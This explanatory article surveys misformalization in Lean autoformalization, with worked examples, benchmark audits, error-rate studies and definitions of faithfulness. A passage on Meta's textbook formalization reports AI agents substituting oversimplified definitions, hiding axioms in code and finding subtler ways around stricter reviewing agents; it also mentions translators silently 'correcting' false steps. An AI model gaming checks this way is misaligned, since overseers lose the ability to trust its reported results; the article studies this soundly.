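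A typing slip can add a variable that nobody intended. By default, Lean may treat an undeclared name as an extra variable instead of reporting an error. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, gives the example of a formula containing sin(2 · pi · x), which uses `pi` instead of Mathlib's name, `Real.pi`. Lean then treats `pi` as a variable that can stand for any number. The correct claim that sin(2πn) = 0 for every whole number n would become the false claim that sin(2cn) = 0 for every number c and every whole number n.

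Ma describes a similar mistake with the symbol `:=`. An AI system translated "let f be this polynomial" as `f : Polynomial ℤ := ...` in the theorem's list of variables. There, `:=` only gives f a default value, which Lean uses if no other is supplied, so the theorem is about every polynomial with integer coefficients rather than just the one in the problem.

### Hypotheses that can never hold

Choosing the wrong kind of number can also make a theorem impossible to apply. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI translators preserve mistakes by altering correct steps of reasoning to make them wrong. One step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers changed a 45 in the step to 51. A translator called Kimina correctly made x a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural power of 3 is 5, so the hypothesis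 can never hold, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lean therefore accepts a proof of the translated step even though the altered step is wrong.

A statement that is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together is vacuous. It takes very little to produce one. A problem in FormalMath, the largest of the audited benchmarks, concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version has this hypothesis:

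`∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n`

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that n can be 0 here, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so when n is 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore includes the equation 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it and the theorem is vacuous.

Zero caused the same trouble in a CombiBench problem from the 2011 IMO shortlist. It concerns an endless word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, where N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word is "ubiquitous" if it occurs somewhere in the endless word followed by a, somewhere followed by b, somewhere preceded by a and somewhere preceded by b. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. The Lean version has one hypothesis that the endless word W has period N, and another to express that N is the smallest period:

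`∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'`

This means that no natural number below N is a period of W. But 0 is below N, and it is a period of every word because shifting a word by 0 leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other. An AI model's proof derived `False` from the case N' = 0 and then deduced the theorem from `False`, without any reasoning about ubiquitous words. The proof is valid, so Lean correctly accepted it. The problem only needs the extra condition `0 < N'`, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected it.

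In another case, the contradiction came from taking a notational convenience literally. An inequality about positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ uses the convention aₙ₊₁ = a₁ so that a formula involving neighbouring terms can wrap around from the last term to the first. The Lean version required all n + 1 terms to be strictly increasing and the last to equal the first. No list with more than one term can satisfy both requirements.

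### Subtraction that stops at zero

In Lean, subtracting or dividing two natural numbers gives another natural number, so subtraction stops at zero and division rounds down. The *Natural numbers* page of Lean's official documentation gives the examples 5 − 10 = 0 and 10 / 4 = 2. It also explains that Lean treats a plain numeral such as 10 as a natural number unless the context requires something else. Someone who writes 1/2 without thinking about types may therefore get 0.

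One FormalMath problem gives a quantity on day t as P = t² − 12t + 180, where t is between 1 and 6, and asks on which day P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version makes t a natural number, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative. Since 12t is larger than t² on every day from 1 to 6, P is 180 on all of them, so the Lean theorem, that P = 160 exactly when t = 2, is false.

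In another FormalMath problem, the same convention reverses the answer. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and more. The first few values of b give:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | the same expression with Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
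| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1. In Lean, N starts at 5, so it lacks 2, and M is the larger set.

Division causes similar errors. The smallest whole number n for which 1/2 < n/9 is 5. But Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest n is then 9, and a Lean theorem that gives the answer as 5 is false.

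### A wrong exponent in the Prime Number Theorem project

Errors like these also get past experts. The Prime Number Theorem states that the number of primes up to x is roughly x / log x, and that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as x grows. Loeffler and Stoll describe a project, led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao, that has built on their work to prove the theorem in Lean and aims to prove sharper versions. In January 2026 the project needed to prove an inequality for a subproject on least common multiples. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, translated the written inequality into Lean. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, recalls that the result type-checked and "looked" right, so the project posted it as a task. AlphaProof, an AI prover from Google DeepMind, solved it very quickly.

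Someone then noticed that the statement used natural-number division in several places where it should have used real division. One was the exponent in n^(3/2). Lean treated the 3 and the 2 as natural numbers and rounded 3/2 down to 1, so the term became n¹. Even a real n would not make 3/2 real, because Lean allows an exponent to be a different kind of number from its base. When n is 10,000, n^(3/2) is a million, but Lean's version is only 10,000. Writing the exponent as `(3/2 : ℝ)` gives the intended meaning.

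Tao approved a correction, which also removed AlphaProof's proof, and opened a new task for the inequality the project needed. He thought the error was probably his fault for not reviewing Copilot's translation carefully enough. A person working on the proof might have noticed that the inequality was suspiciously easy or oddly written, whereas an AI tool may just prove it.

Tao also thought the project would have discovered the mistake eventually, when someone tried to apply the inequality elsewhere. Errors in intermediate results often surface this way, because the proof of a larger theorem needs the intermediate result in a particular form and will usually fail if the form is wrong. But as he notes, this works only if the final theorems are correctly stated. Nothing later in the project depends on a final theorem, so a mistake there can go unnoticed. He called the incident a minor speedbump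 and still thought the AI tools saved time overall.

### Why 1/0 equals 0

Mathlib sets both 1/0 and the square root of any negative real number to 0. Many proof assistants use such junk values because they make proofs shorter, as Paulson explained in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021). For example, the law (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds for every z, since both sides are 0 when z is 0, so users can apply it without first proving that z isn't 0. Some laws, such as x/x = 1, still require x to be nonzero.

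The choice of 0 as the value of x/0 matters. Kevin Buzzard once wrote that 0/0 might as well be 37, to stress that it only needs to have some value. In *Documenting lean pitfalls*, a discussion he started, Niels Voss (2025) objected that Mathlib's lemmas do rely on particular junk values, and Buzzard agreed that some are better than others. If dividing by 0 always gave 37, the law (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z would fail at z = 0, because 37 is not 37 + 37.

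One alternative is to make division take a third input, a proof that the divisor isn't zero. N. G. de Bruijn pioneered this in his early proof system AUTOMATH. This approach rules out 1/0 but makes ordinary arithmetic laborious. When Axel Boldt complained about junk values on the Lean forum, Jireh Loreaux invited him to write 1/(2/3 + 4/5) in this style, which requires proofs that 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5 are all nonzero. Another alternative is a logic in which some expressions have no value. In these logics, even x = x can fail when x is undefined. Paulson reports that they never caught on.

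In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Boldt (2025) worried that a division by zero might be hidden deep inside a long proof, since many well-known "proofs" that 1 = 0 depend on one. For example, if a and b are both 1, then (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b, and cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, or 2 = 1. In Lean, this argument fails at the cancellation. Dividing both sides by a − b only gives 0 = 0, and the theorem that permits cancelling requires a proof that a − b is not zero. Bhavik Mehta told Boldt that, more generally, junk values can't make Lean accept an incorrect proof, but they can give a reasonable-looking statement an unintended meaning.

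### The slope of a jump

The step function H is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for zero and positive numbers. Its graph jumps at 0, so H has no derivative there. Mathlib defines `deriv f x` as the derivative of f at x if there is one, and 0 otherwise. As Ma shows, `deriv H 0 = 0` is therefore true in Lean.

Someone who writes this to express "H has derivative 0 at 0" has turned a false claim into a true one. The claim should be written as `HasDerivAt H 0 0`, which means that H has a derivative at 0 and that the derivative is 0. Lean can prove that this is false.

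H is flat everywhere except at the jump, so `deriv H x = 0` holds for every x. This matters for the familiar theorem that a function whose derivative is 0 everywhere is constant. The obvious Lean version is:

`(∀ x, deriv f x = 0) → ∀ x y, f x = f y`

The statement is false because H satisfies the hypothesis but isn't constant. Mathlib's version of the theorem, `is_const_of_deriv_eq_zero`, also requires f to be differentiable, which excludes H.

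Mathlib similarly gives an integral the value 0 when the integral doesn't exist under its standard definition. The integral of sin(x)/x from 1 to R approaches about 0.62 as R grows, because the areas above and below the axis shrink and increasingly cancel. But Mathlib's standard integral exists only if the total area is finite when every area is counted as positive, and here that total is infinite. The integral from 1 to infinity, written directly, therefore equals 0 in Lean. To get about 0.62, an author has to write the limit of the integrals from 1 to R.

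Another problem asks for an indefinite integral, which is a formula plus a constant C. Mathlib has no indefinite integral, and the AI translation used the symbol for an integral over the whole real line. An integral over the whole line is a single number, which can't equal the formula plus C for every value of C, so the Lean statement is false.

A junk value can also enter through notation that looks harmless. The numbers below −3 have −3 as their least upper bound. In Voss's discussion, Floris van Doorn proved in Lean that the following bound is 0:

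`⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x`

Lean interprets this as one least upper bound inside another. For each real number x, the inner bound is taken over all proofs that x is below −3. A number such as 37 has no such proof, so Lean takes the least upper bound of an empty collection, for which the junk value is 0. The outer bound covers all the numbers below −3 together with 0, so it is 0. Writing the numbers as a set instead, as in `sSup {x : ℝ | x < -3}`, gives −3.

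### How a wrong definition spreads

Someone who wants to work with stationary points, where the slope of a function is zero, might write this definition:

`def StationaryPoint (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) : Prop := deriv f x = 0`

Under this definition, the jump of H is a stationary point, and so is every sharp corner on a graph. Theorems about stationary points now cover these points too, which makes some of the theorems false. In calculus, a stationary point of a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards, is always a minimum, but in Lean this is false. Let f(x) be the larger of x and 2x. Its graph is convex, with slope 1 to the left of 0 and slope 2 to the right. The graph rises everywhere, so f has no minimum, but the corner at 0 counts as a stationary point. Other theorems need fewer assumptions. In calculus, the theorem that a minimum is always a stationary point requires f to be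 differentiable there. Under this definition it is true of every function, because a minimum where f is not differentiable is stationary by default.

Nothing in the theorems themselves would show a reader the problem. The false one would look like this:

`(hf : ConvexOn ℝ Set.univ f) (hx : StationaryPoint f x) : ∀ y, f x ≤ f y`

In words, if f is convex and x is a stationary point of f, then f(x) is the smallest value of f. This matches the textbook statement, and the line contains no derivative that might make a reader suspicious. To find the mistake, a reader has to look up `StationaryPoint` and also find out what `deriv` does at a corner. If another definition uses `StationaryPoint`, such as that of a function with only finitely many stationary points, the reader has one more definition to look up. Someone who tries to prove the false theorem will get stuck and may investigate, but nobody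 has a reason to investigate when a wrong definition makes a theorem too easy to prove.

This happened on a small scale with the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement that David Loeffler first announced lacked the clause `s ≠ 1`, and zeta's junk value at 1 was inherited from an earlier step in the definition rather than chosen. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger in discussions after Buzzard posted about the work on Twitter. The statement turned out to be correct, but somebody had to prove that the junk value isn't 0 to confirm this. Loeffler and Stoll call the episode "somewhat embarrassing". Buzzard and Ellenberg could spot the problem because every number theorist knows that zeta is undefined at 1, but with a less familiar function it might have gone unnoticed.

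The risk is greater where Mathlib has no ready definition and authors have to write their own or use a similar one. In *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026), a physicist worked with AI systems to translate 200 university physics problems and their solutions into Lean. About half of the problems use vector calculus or the notation of quantum mechanics, neither of which Lean supports directly, so the translations rely on substitutes. All 200 translations compile, but an AI judge found that only 72% preserve the logical content of the original problem.

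### Are junk values harmless?

Mathlib's contributors have debated junk values many times and mostly defend them. They argue that a junk value does no harm in a theorem with the right hypotheses. Anyone worried that a function might not be differentiable, or that a divisor might be 0, can add the usual condition to the theorem, as Mathlib's contributors did with `s ≠ 1`. Paulson adds that if a theorem doesn't mention division, the value of 1/0 can't affect its meaning, even if its proof uses division.

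Boldt was not fully reassured, and his best example was a widely used theorem, the substitution rule, which says that one integral of a function g equals another integral after a change of variables. The Lean version places no condition on g. Boldt feared that one integral might not exist, and so be 0 by convention, while the other existed and happened to be 0. The equation would then be true for a meaningless reason. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that a well-built library should have a companion theorem nearby, and that Mathlib does. The companion theorem shows that one integral exists exactly when the other does, so the case Boldt feared can't arise. But a reader has to know about this theorem, since the substitution rule alone doesn't rule that case out.

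So the defence succeeds for proofs, and for theorems that careful people have written and surrounded with companions. It is weaker for new statements, where the author may not realise that a condition is missing. A textbook exercise in ProofNet is to prove an inequality between sums in which j runs from 1 to n:

(∑ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (∑ j aⱼ²) × (∑ bⱼ²/j)

The Lean version counts from 0 to n − 1 instead, so the last sum begins with a division by 0. Lean takes that term to be 0 and accepts the statement, which is false. With n = 1 and both numbers equal to 1, it becomes 1 ≤ 0. If Lean had required a proof that each divisor is nonzero, the author would have seen the mistake. Loreaux acknowledges that people may misinterpret statements because of junk values, but says the community is convinced that the convenience is worth it.

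## How often formalizations miss the intended meaning

To estimate how often formalizations miss the intended meaning, someone has to take formal statements that weren't chosen for being wrong and check whether each one means the same as the original text. This is slow work for experts, so researchers often rely on programs that detect certain kinds of error, or on AI models that act as judges. Published error rates range from about 1% of translations to more than 90%, partly because the translators differ so much and partly because the studies count different things.

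### Ten thousand statements checked by program

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of checkers over 13 released versions of the five benchmarks they audited, a total of 10,318 problems. Each checker is a Lean program that looks for one kind of flaw. For example, when the division checker finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and warns if it can't. Other checkers search for numbers that refute the statement, or for a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. The audit produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases the program proved that something was wrong.

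The audit's 4,833 warnings on 10,318 statements don't show that 47% of the statements are faulty. Many warnings are false alarms, because a divisor may be nonzero for a reason that the checker can't find. In ProverBench, an AI filter dismissed about a third of the warnings without dismissing any confirmed error. One statement can also set off several checkers. The audit also counts many problems more than once, because the 13 versions overlap heavily: seven are versions of miniF2F and one is a subset of FormalMath.

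The 398 proven cases also need careful interpretation because half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. An AI prover could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything. This is a serious loophole in a test, but the axiom's statement may still be an accurate translation.

The checkers proved 141 faults in FormalMath's 5,560 problems, so at most 2.5% of its statements have a proven fault. The true share of misformalizations could be far higher, because the checkers can only prove that a statement is false or vacuous. If a translation leaves out half of the question, the remaining half is usually true and provable, so the checkers find no fault.

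To find out how such faults affect test scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven faults from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two AI provers. The original statements were unprovable, so both provers scored 0 out of 20. On the corrected statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Faulty problems can therefore make a prover look worse than it is.

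The loss is small for these two provers. If 2.5% of a benchmark's problems are impossible, and a prover could solve 15% of those after repair, its score is lower by less than 0.4 percentage points. But a prover that could solve nearly every problem would lose almost the full 2.5 points, so impossible problems matter more as provers improve.

Statements that are weaker than the original problem raise scores instead. The same team found that provers did worse on ProofNet#, a version of ProofNet with human corrections, than on the original. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and its overall score may look reasonable because they partly cancel out.

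### miniF2F as a real competition

Human readers can catch errors that programs miss. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, went through all 488 problems in miniF2F, each of which is written in both English and Lean. They also asked how well an AI system would do in a competition made up of these problems. It would have to read each problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove the result, and it would get credit only if a person agreed that the theorem matched the problem.

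The whole system's headline success rate was about 36%, lower than published results had suggested. The best translator reportedly got 97% of the problems right and the best prover solved about 69%, so if the two rates were independent, the system would succeed about 67% of the time.

Both published figures were too favorable. The 97% came from an AI judge, while human experts who read output from the same translator, Herald, put its accuracy at about 66%. Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, which gave the judge many chances to approve a bad translation. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly approved just 3% of bad translations would approve at least one out of 128 bad translations about 98% of the time. When Herald had only one attempt at each problem, the AI judge was a little stricter than the humans.

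The provers' 69% overstated their ability because they had started from miniF2F's own Lean statements, which are often easier than the original problems. Ospanov and colleagues found that the English and Lean versions differed in more than half of the problems, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible as stated. Many others were easier than the originals, for example because they left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or included the answer that contestants were supposed to find.

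They released two repaired versions. In the simpler one, the English and the Lean match, and the English gives the answer wherever the Lean does. The other restores the problems as the competitions set them, so the system has to find the answer as well. The strongest pair of programs, Kimina's translator and the prover Goedel-V2, got these results on the half of miniF2F reserved for testing:

| Version of miniF2F | Problems for which Lean accepted a proof | Problems for which the theorem also matched the problem |
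|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Repaired, with answers given | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Repaired, as set in competition | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original version of miniF2F, graders gave no credit to more than a third of the accepted proofs because they proved statements much easier than the real problems. The experts had already discarded translations that departed from miniF2F's English problem statements, so many of these mismatches probably come from the English statements, which were sometimes incomplete or different from the competition problems.

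Part of the rise from 49.2% to 69.7% comes from adding the answers to the English text, so that a Lean statement that reveals the answer counts as faithful. The competition version doesn't allow this, and the pair reached 61.5% on it. That is still well above 49.2%, even though the problems are harder, so repairing the benchmark also raised the score.

### Harder mathematics and newer translators

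Unlike olympiad problems, which mostly use notions that Mathlib already defines, graduate mathematics often uses notions it lacks. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder this makes translation. It collects about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best system correctly translated 9.8% of the theorems, examples and exercises, and the best result for definitions was 16.7%. On about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites, the best result was 2.6%.

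These numbers are so low mainly because most of the translations don't compile. "Correct" means that Lean accepts the code and an AI judge finds it faithful. ReForm, the translator that got 9.8%, produced code that compiled for only 19.0% of the statements, and the judge passed 48.4% of that code. The best system for definitions was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its code compiled for 28.5% of them, and the judge passed 58.5% of that code. The judge therefore rejected roughly half of ReForm's compiling statements and two-fifths of gpt-oss-120b's compiling definitions, though it agreed with human labels only 75% to 80% of the time.

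Definitions passed the judge more often than statements did, which is a little surprising. This was true even when gpt-oss-120b translated both, as the judge passed only 35.9% of its compiling statements under the same prompt. Errors in definitions usually matter more, though, because they carry over to the statements that use those definitions.

Kimina's translator did much worse on the graduate statements than on miniF2F. Human experts accepted 88% of its first attempts on the test half of miniF2F. On the graduate statements, 27.3% of its output compiled, and the AI judge passed only 8.4% of the output that compiled. The difference in judges is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

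*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports a much lower error rate for graduate mathematics. In a pilot study, 19% of the formal statements a translator produced for graduate-level analysis did not mean what the source meant. In a later set of 384 translations, which two experts labelled independently, the rate was 19.4%. These figures may well be right, but they are hard to use. The workshop paper doesn't name the translator, so readers can't tell which current systems resemble it, and it describes the pilot only briefly, as 400 randomly chosen outputs. It also gives a total of 2,183 pairs for its main benchmark, but the table adds up to 2,132.

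The most recent figures come from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), last revised in October. It tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements and counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two AI judges, from different companies, both found it faithful. In a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time. It erred mostly by rejecting good translations.

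One of the systems was an agent that could use Lean and other tools. It produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements, but code that also passed the judges for only 57.7%. People then reviewed every rejection and confirmed errors in the translations of 23.8% of the statements, so at least 27% of the agent's compiling translations were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off to see what each one contributed. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but nearly half of these additional translations failed the test of meaning. This makes sense, because Lean's error messages help an AI system write code that compiles, and the system can get code to compile by changing what the statement means.

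Newer models did far better. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own single-attempt translations. Of the newer models' 54 combined rejections, 50 turned out to be mistakes by the judges. The other four were translation errors, about 1% of roughly 430 compiling translations.

This 1% is probably somewhat too low. It leaves out any bad translations that the judges accepted, though they rarely accepted one. AI systems also did the final review of the rejections, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own work. Zhang and colleagues had validated the review method against human labels, but those labels were for a different system's errors. Even a rate several times higher would be far below the agent's 27%.

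The following table collects the results, leaving out translations that didn't compile:

| Material | Translator | Who judged | Translations found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | Kimina, first attempt | People | At most 12% |
| Graduate analysis | Unnamed | People | 19% |
| University-level statements | Agent with tools | AI judges, then people | At least 27% |
| University-level statements | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | AI judges, then AI review | About 1% |
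| Graduate definitions | gpt-oss-120b | AI judge | 42% |
| Graduate theorems, examples and exercises | ReForm | AI judge | 52% |
| Graduate theorems, examples and exercises | Kimina | AI judge | 92% |

Smaller, specialised translators make far more errors on harder statements. It is unclear whether difficulty affects the newest general models as much, because the figures for graduate textbooks come from much weaker systems. The misformalization rate also depends on the translator, ranging from about 1% to at least 27% on the same 227 university-level statements. In *FormalScience*, 28% of the physics translations failed an AI judge's test, which suggests that misformalization is more likely in subjects Mathlib doesn't support directly.

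### What happens to false statements

Most of these tests ask an AI system to translate true statements. Someone using Lean to check an argument also needs false steps to stay false when translated, or the translation will hide the mistakes they are looking for. To test this in *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads, and made a false version of each. AI judges found 97.8% of the altered steps invalid, and a human check largely agreed.

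After each translation, an AI prover tried to prove the Lean statement and to refute it. If it refuted the translation of a correct step, or proved the translation of an incorrect one, the translation was unfaithful. This method doesn't need a judge to compare the Lean with the English, because Lean checks the proof or refutation.

All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best at keeping true steps true, but on the three harder datasets it was the most likely to "correct" a false step without flagging the change. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training translators to produce statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned false steps into provable statements less often.

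The method can only give a lower bound on the error rate. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every true step and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score while discarding all of the content. The prover may also fail to prove or disprove a statement, and the test doesn't count such cases as errors unless the translator failed to produce usable Lean.

### From single statements to whole textbooks

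Translating a whole textbook is different from translating its theorems one at a time, because a book sets up conventions early and then relies on them. Axler's linear algebra textbook explains that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, and a later exercise about a vector space V doesn't repeat this. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out that the ProofNet benchmark's official formalization of the exercise covered only complex vector spaces until other experts judged it unfaithful and corrected it. The mistake omits the real case from a single exercise, but in a full library it would also block every later theorem that needed the result for real vector spaces.

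Feng and colleagues assembled 460 pairs of texts and translations, along with the surrounding material, to study such errors. The translation was unfaithful in 296 of the pairs, or 64%. The pairs come from existing collections, at least one of which had deliberately balanced good and bad examples, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often translations fail.

They also prepared 146 items without the surrounding text and the assumptions needed to interpret them. In 85 of these, it was impossible to say whether the translation was faithful, because reasonable readings of the text led to different verdicts. They had chosen the items partly for this purpose, so the proportion doesn't carry over to other tests. But a judge who sees only one sentence and its Lean version sometimes has to guess what the sentence meant, and published error rates for single statements may include some of these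 guesses.

Meta has made the largest attempts to translate whole textbooks. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report that about 30,000 AI agents spent a week translating a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics into 5,900 Lean declarations (named items such as definitions and theorems). Two months later, in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported on 26 textbooks and more than 45,000 declarations. They call the result a "verified library" and conclude that translating the core of graduate mathematics is now technically and economically feasible.

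Meta used three AI judges to check that each Lean statement matched the text of its source book and that the proof was genuine. The judges could look up the definitions each statement depended on. Of the 4,007 statements the system set out to translate, 2,855 (71.3%) met the standard.

The other 28.7% aren't all misformalizations, because a faithful statement with an unfinished proof also counts as a failure. The 2,855 successes may not all be faithful either, since AI judges assessed their faithfulness. The standard for proofs is also looser than the word "verified" suggests. A theorem can count as a success even if it relies on another theorem from the book whose own proof contains `sorry`.

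Success varied widely between subjects, from 98.9% in real analysis to 40.0% in Lie groups, a branch of algebra and geometry with many prerequisites. The real analysis translation took 2,224 lines of Lean, about 13 per success, while the one for Lie groups took 50,594, nearly 700 per success. The *MathAtlas* data fit this pattern, as items from textbooks on Lie algebras and quantum groups have prerequisite chains averaging about 50 steps, compared with about six for set theory and logic. Agents can get more definitions wrong when they have to build more before stating a theorem.

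Rammal and colleagues report that some agents replaced difficult objects, such as manifolds, with oversimplified definitions, which could distort the meaning of many statements that depended on them. Other agents hid axioms deep in the code. When the reviewing agents became stricter, the agents writing the code found subtler ways around them. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to formalizing a single logic textbook. An agent plans the definitions before any Lean is written, and a validator looks for vacuous theorems and missing cases.

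Human experts inspected the translation of one book, and their conclusions agreed with the automated evaluation, which is some evidence that Meta's judges were broadly reliable. But one book isn't enough to show how well the judges did on the other 25, especially in subjects as different as real analysis and Lie groups. Rammal and colleagues acknowledge that the code is, overall, not as good as experts would write.

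Lean experts' complaints about the library don't show how often its statements miss the intended meaning. A better estimate would require people to read a random sample of the 2,855 accepted statements and the definitions they use. In its June slides, Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on "faithfulness checking, anti-cheating and quality control" among the project's next steps.

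## What makes a formal statement faithful

The judges in these studies mostly relied on their own sense of what it takes for a Lean statement to mean the same as a text. An exact definition would help with disputed cases, and might let a program do the judging. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines a translation as correct if it is equivalent to the text under a chosen criterion of semantic equivalence. One text can then have several faithful translations that differ in names, structure or level of abstraction, and two differently worded texts can share a translation. But the definition doesn't say which criterion to use, and the obvious one doesn't work.

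### Any two theorems are equivalent

The obvious criterion is provable equivalence to a trusted formal version of the intended statement, called a reference. A new translation counts as faithful if Lean can prove that it holds exactly when the reference holds.

Take the sentences that Bastounis and colleagues used, about odd numbers and primes:

- P: for every N, there is an odd number greater than N.
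- Q: for every N, there is a prime number greater than N.

P is true because 2N + 1 is odd and greater than N. Q is Euclid's theorem. Multiply all the numbers from 1 to N and add 1. Every number from 2 to N leaves remainder 1 when it divides the result, so any prime factor of the result is greater than N. Suppose Lean has both proofs, under the names `hP` and `hQ`. Then it also accepts this:

`theorem odd_iff_prime : P ↔ Q := ⟨fun _ => hQ, fun _ => hP⟩`

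Any two statements that have proofs are provably equivalent. If P and Q are both proved, we can show that P implies Q by returning the proof of Q without using the proof of P, and the converse works the same way. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example that "5 is prime" is equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational". Any two statements that Lean can refute are also equivalent, because a false statement implies everything. Provable equivalence therefore sorts all settled statements into two groups, the proved and the refuted.

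Q can be used to prove P, since every prime above 2 is odd. P doesn't help prove Q, because knowing that there are plenty of odd numbers doesn't help us find primes. But provable equivalence only requires a proof in each direction, even if that proof never uses its assumption.

This also makes the test worse as provers improve. In October 2026 nobody could have proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2, so the test would not have accepted "1 + 1 = 2" as a translation of the hypothesis. Since November the equivalence has been a one-line corollary of the proof of the hypothesis, although neither statement has changed its meaning. Li and colleagues saw this effect when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol 104 pairs of statements that they had judged not to be equivalent. Under two prompts that allowed any valid proof, it proved both directions for 43 of the pairs with one prompt and 45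 with the other.

Provable equivalence is a much better test for definitions than for finished statements, because it compares two definitions on every object they apply to but compares two statements only on whether they are true. The definitions of "odd" and "prime", for example, fail the test because 9 is odd but not prime.

This is a reason to compare statements part by part. Feng and colleagues had experts link each phrase of a text to the Lean code that expresses it, and label each link as faithful or unfaithful. An expert working this way would link "odd" to `Nat.Prime` and see the mistake. For texts that were ambiguous without their context, Feng and colleagues also wrote a second context that reversed the verdict on the same Lean code. Whether a formal statement is faithful therefore depends on the context of the original sentence, and a definition of faithfulness should include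 that context as well as the sentence and the code.

### A probabilistic definition

Mohammad and Sheikh proposed a definition in June 2026 that doesn't rely on a single reference, since competent mathematicians may formalize the same sentence differently. For a text N, they imagine drawing a formal statement I at random from those that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing N. A translation F is ε-faithful to N if

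Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε.

Here T is Lean with Mathlib, and T ⊢ means "T proves". If ε is 0.05, F must be provably equivalent to at least 95% of the acceptable versions, weighted by how likely each is to be drawn.

The objection to provable equivalence also applies here. Let N be "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and let F be the Lean statement that there are infinitely many primes. Every acceptable version of N is a theorem, and so is F, so F is provably equivalent to all of them. The probability is therefore 1, and F is 0-faithful, the best possible result. The same is true of 1 + 1 = 2 and of any vacuous theorem. Using many references doesn't help when all of them are theorems.

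Mohammad and Sheikh compare "fingerprints" instead of computing this probability directly. A statement's fingerprint records which of a set of test statements follow from it and which imply it. A theorem implies exactly those test statements that are theorems, and every test statement implies it, so all theorems would have the same fingerprint if the prover could find every proof. The method can still tell theorems apart in practice, because the prover has only 30 seconds and a few proof commands for each implication, and often fails to find a proof that doesn't use the assumed statement. So the result depends on how weak the prover is.

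They do acknowledge a blind spot they call convention drift. A translation may use a different notational convention from the text in a way that no test statement can reveal, because the difference is "invisible to provability". But by their own definition, the difference between any two theorems is also invisible to provability.

### Limiting the proof

One way to avoid the collapse is to use a deliberately weak prover. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, begin with definitional equality, under which Lean treats two expressions as the same if they reduce to the same thing by computation and unfolding definitions. This is too strict. For a natural number n, Lean's definition of addition makes n + 0 the same as n, but not 0 + n. Under their looser metric, BEq, two statements count as equivalent if an AI model can derive each from the other using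 only eleven proof commands. Liu and colleagues reason that people call two statements equivalent when they can see it quickly, so a short proof should be enough.

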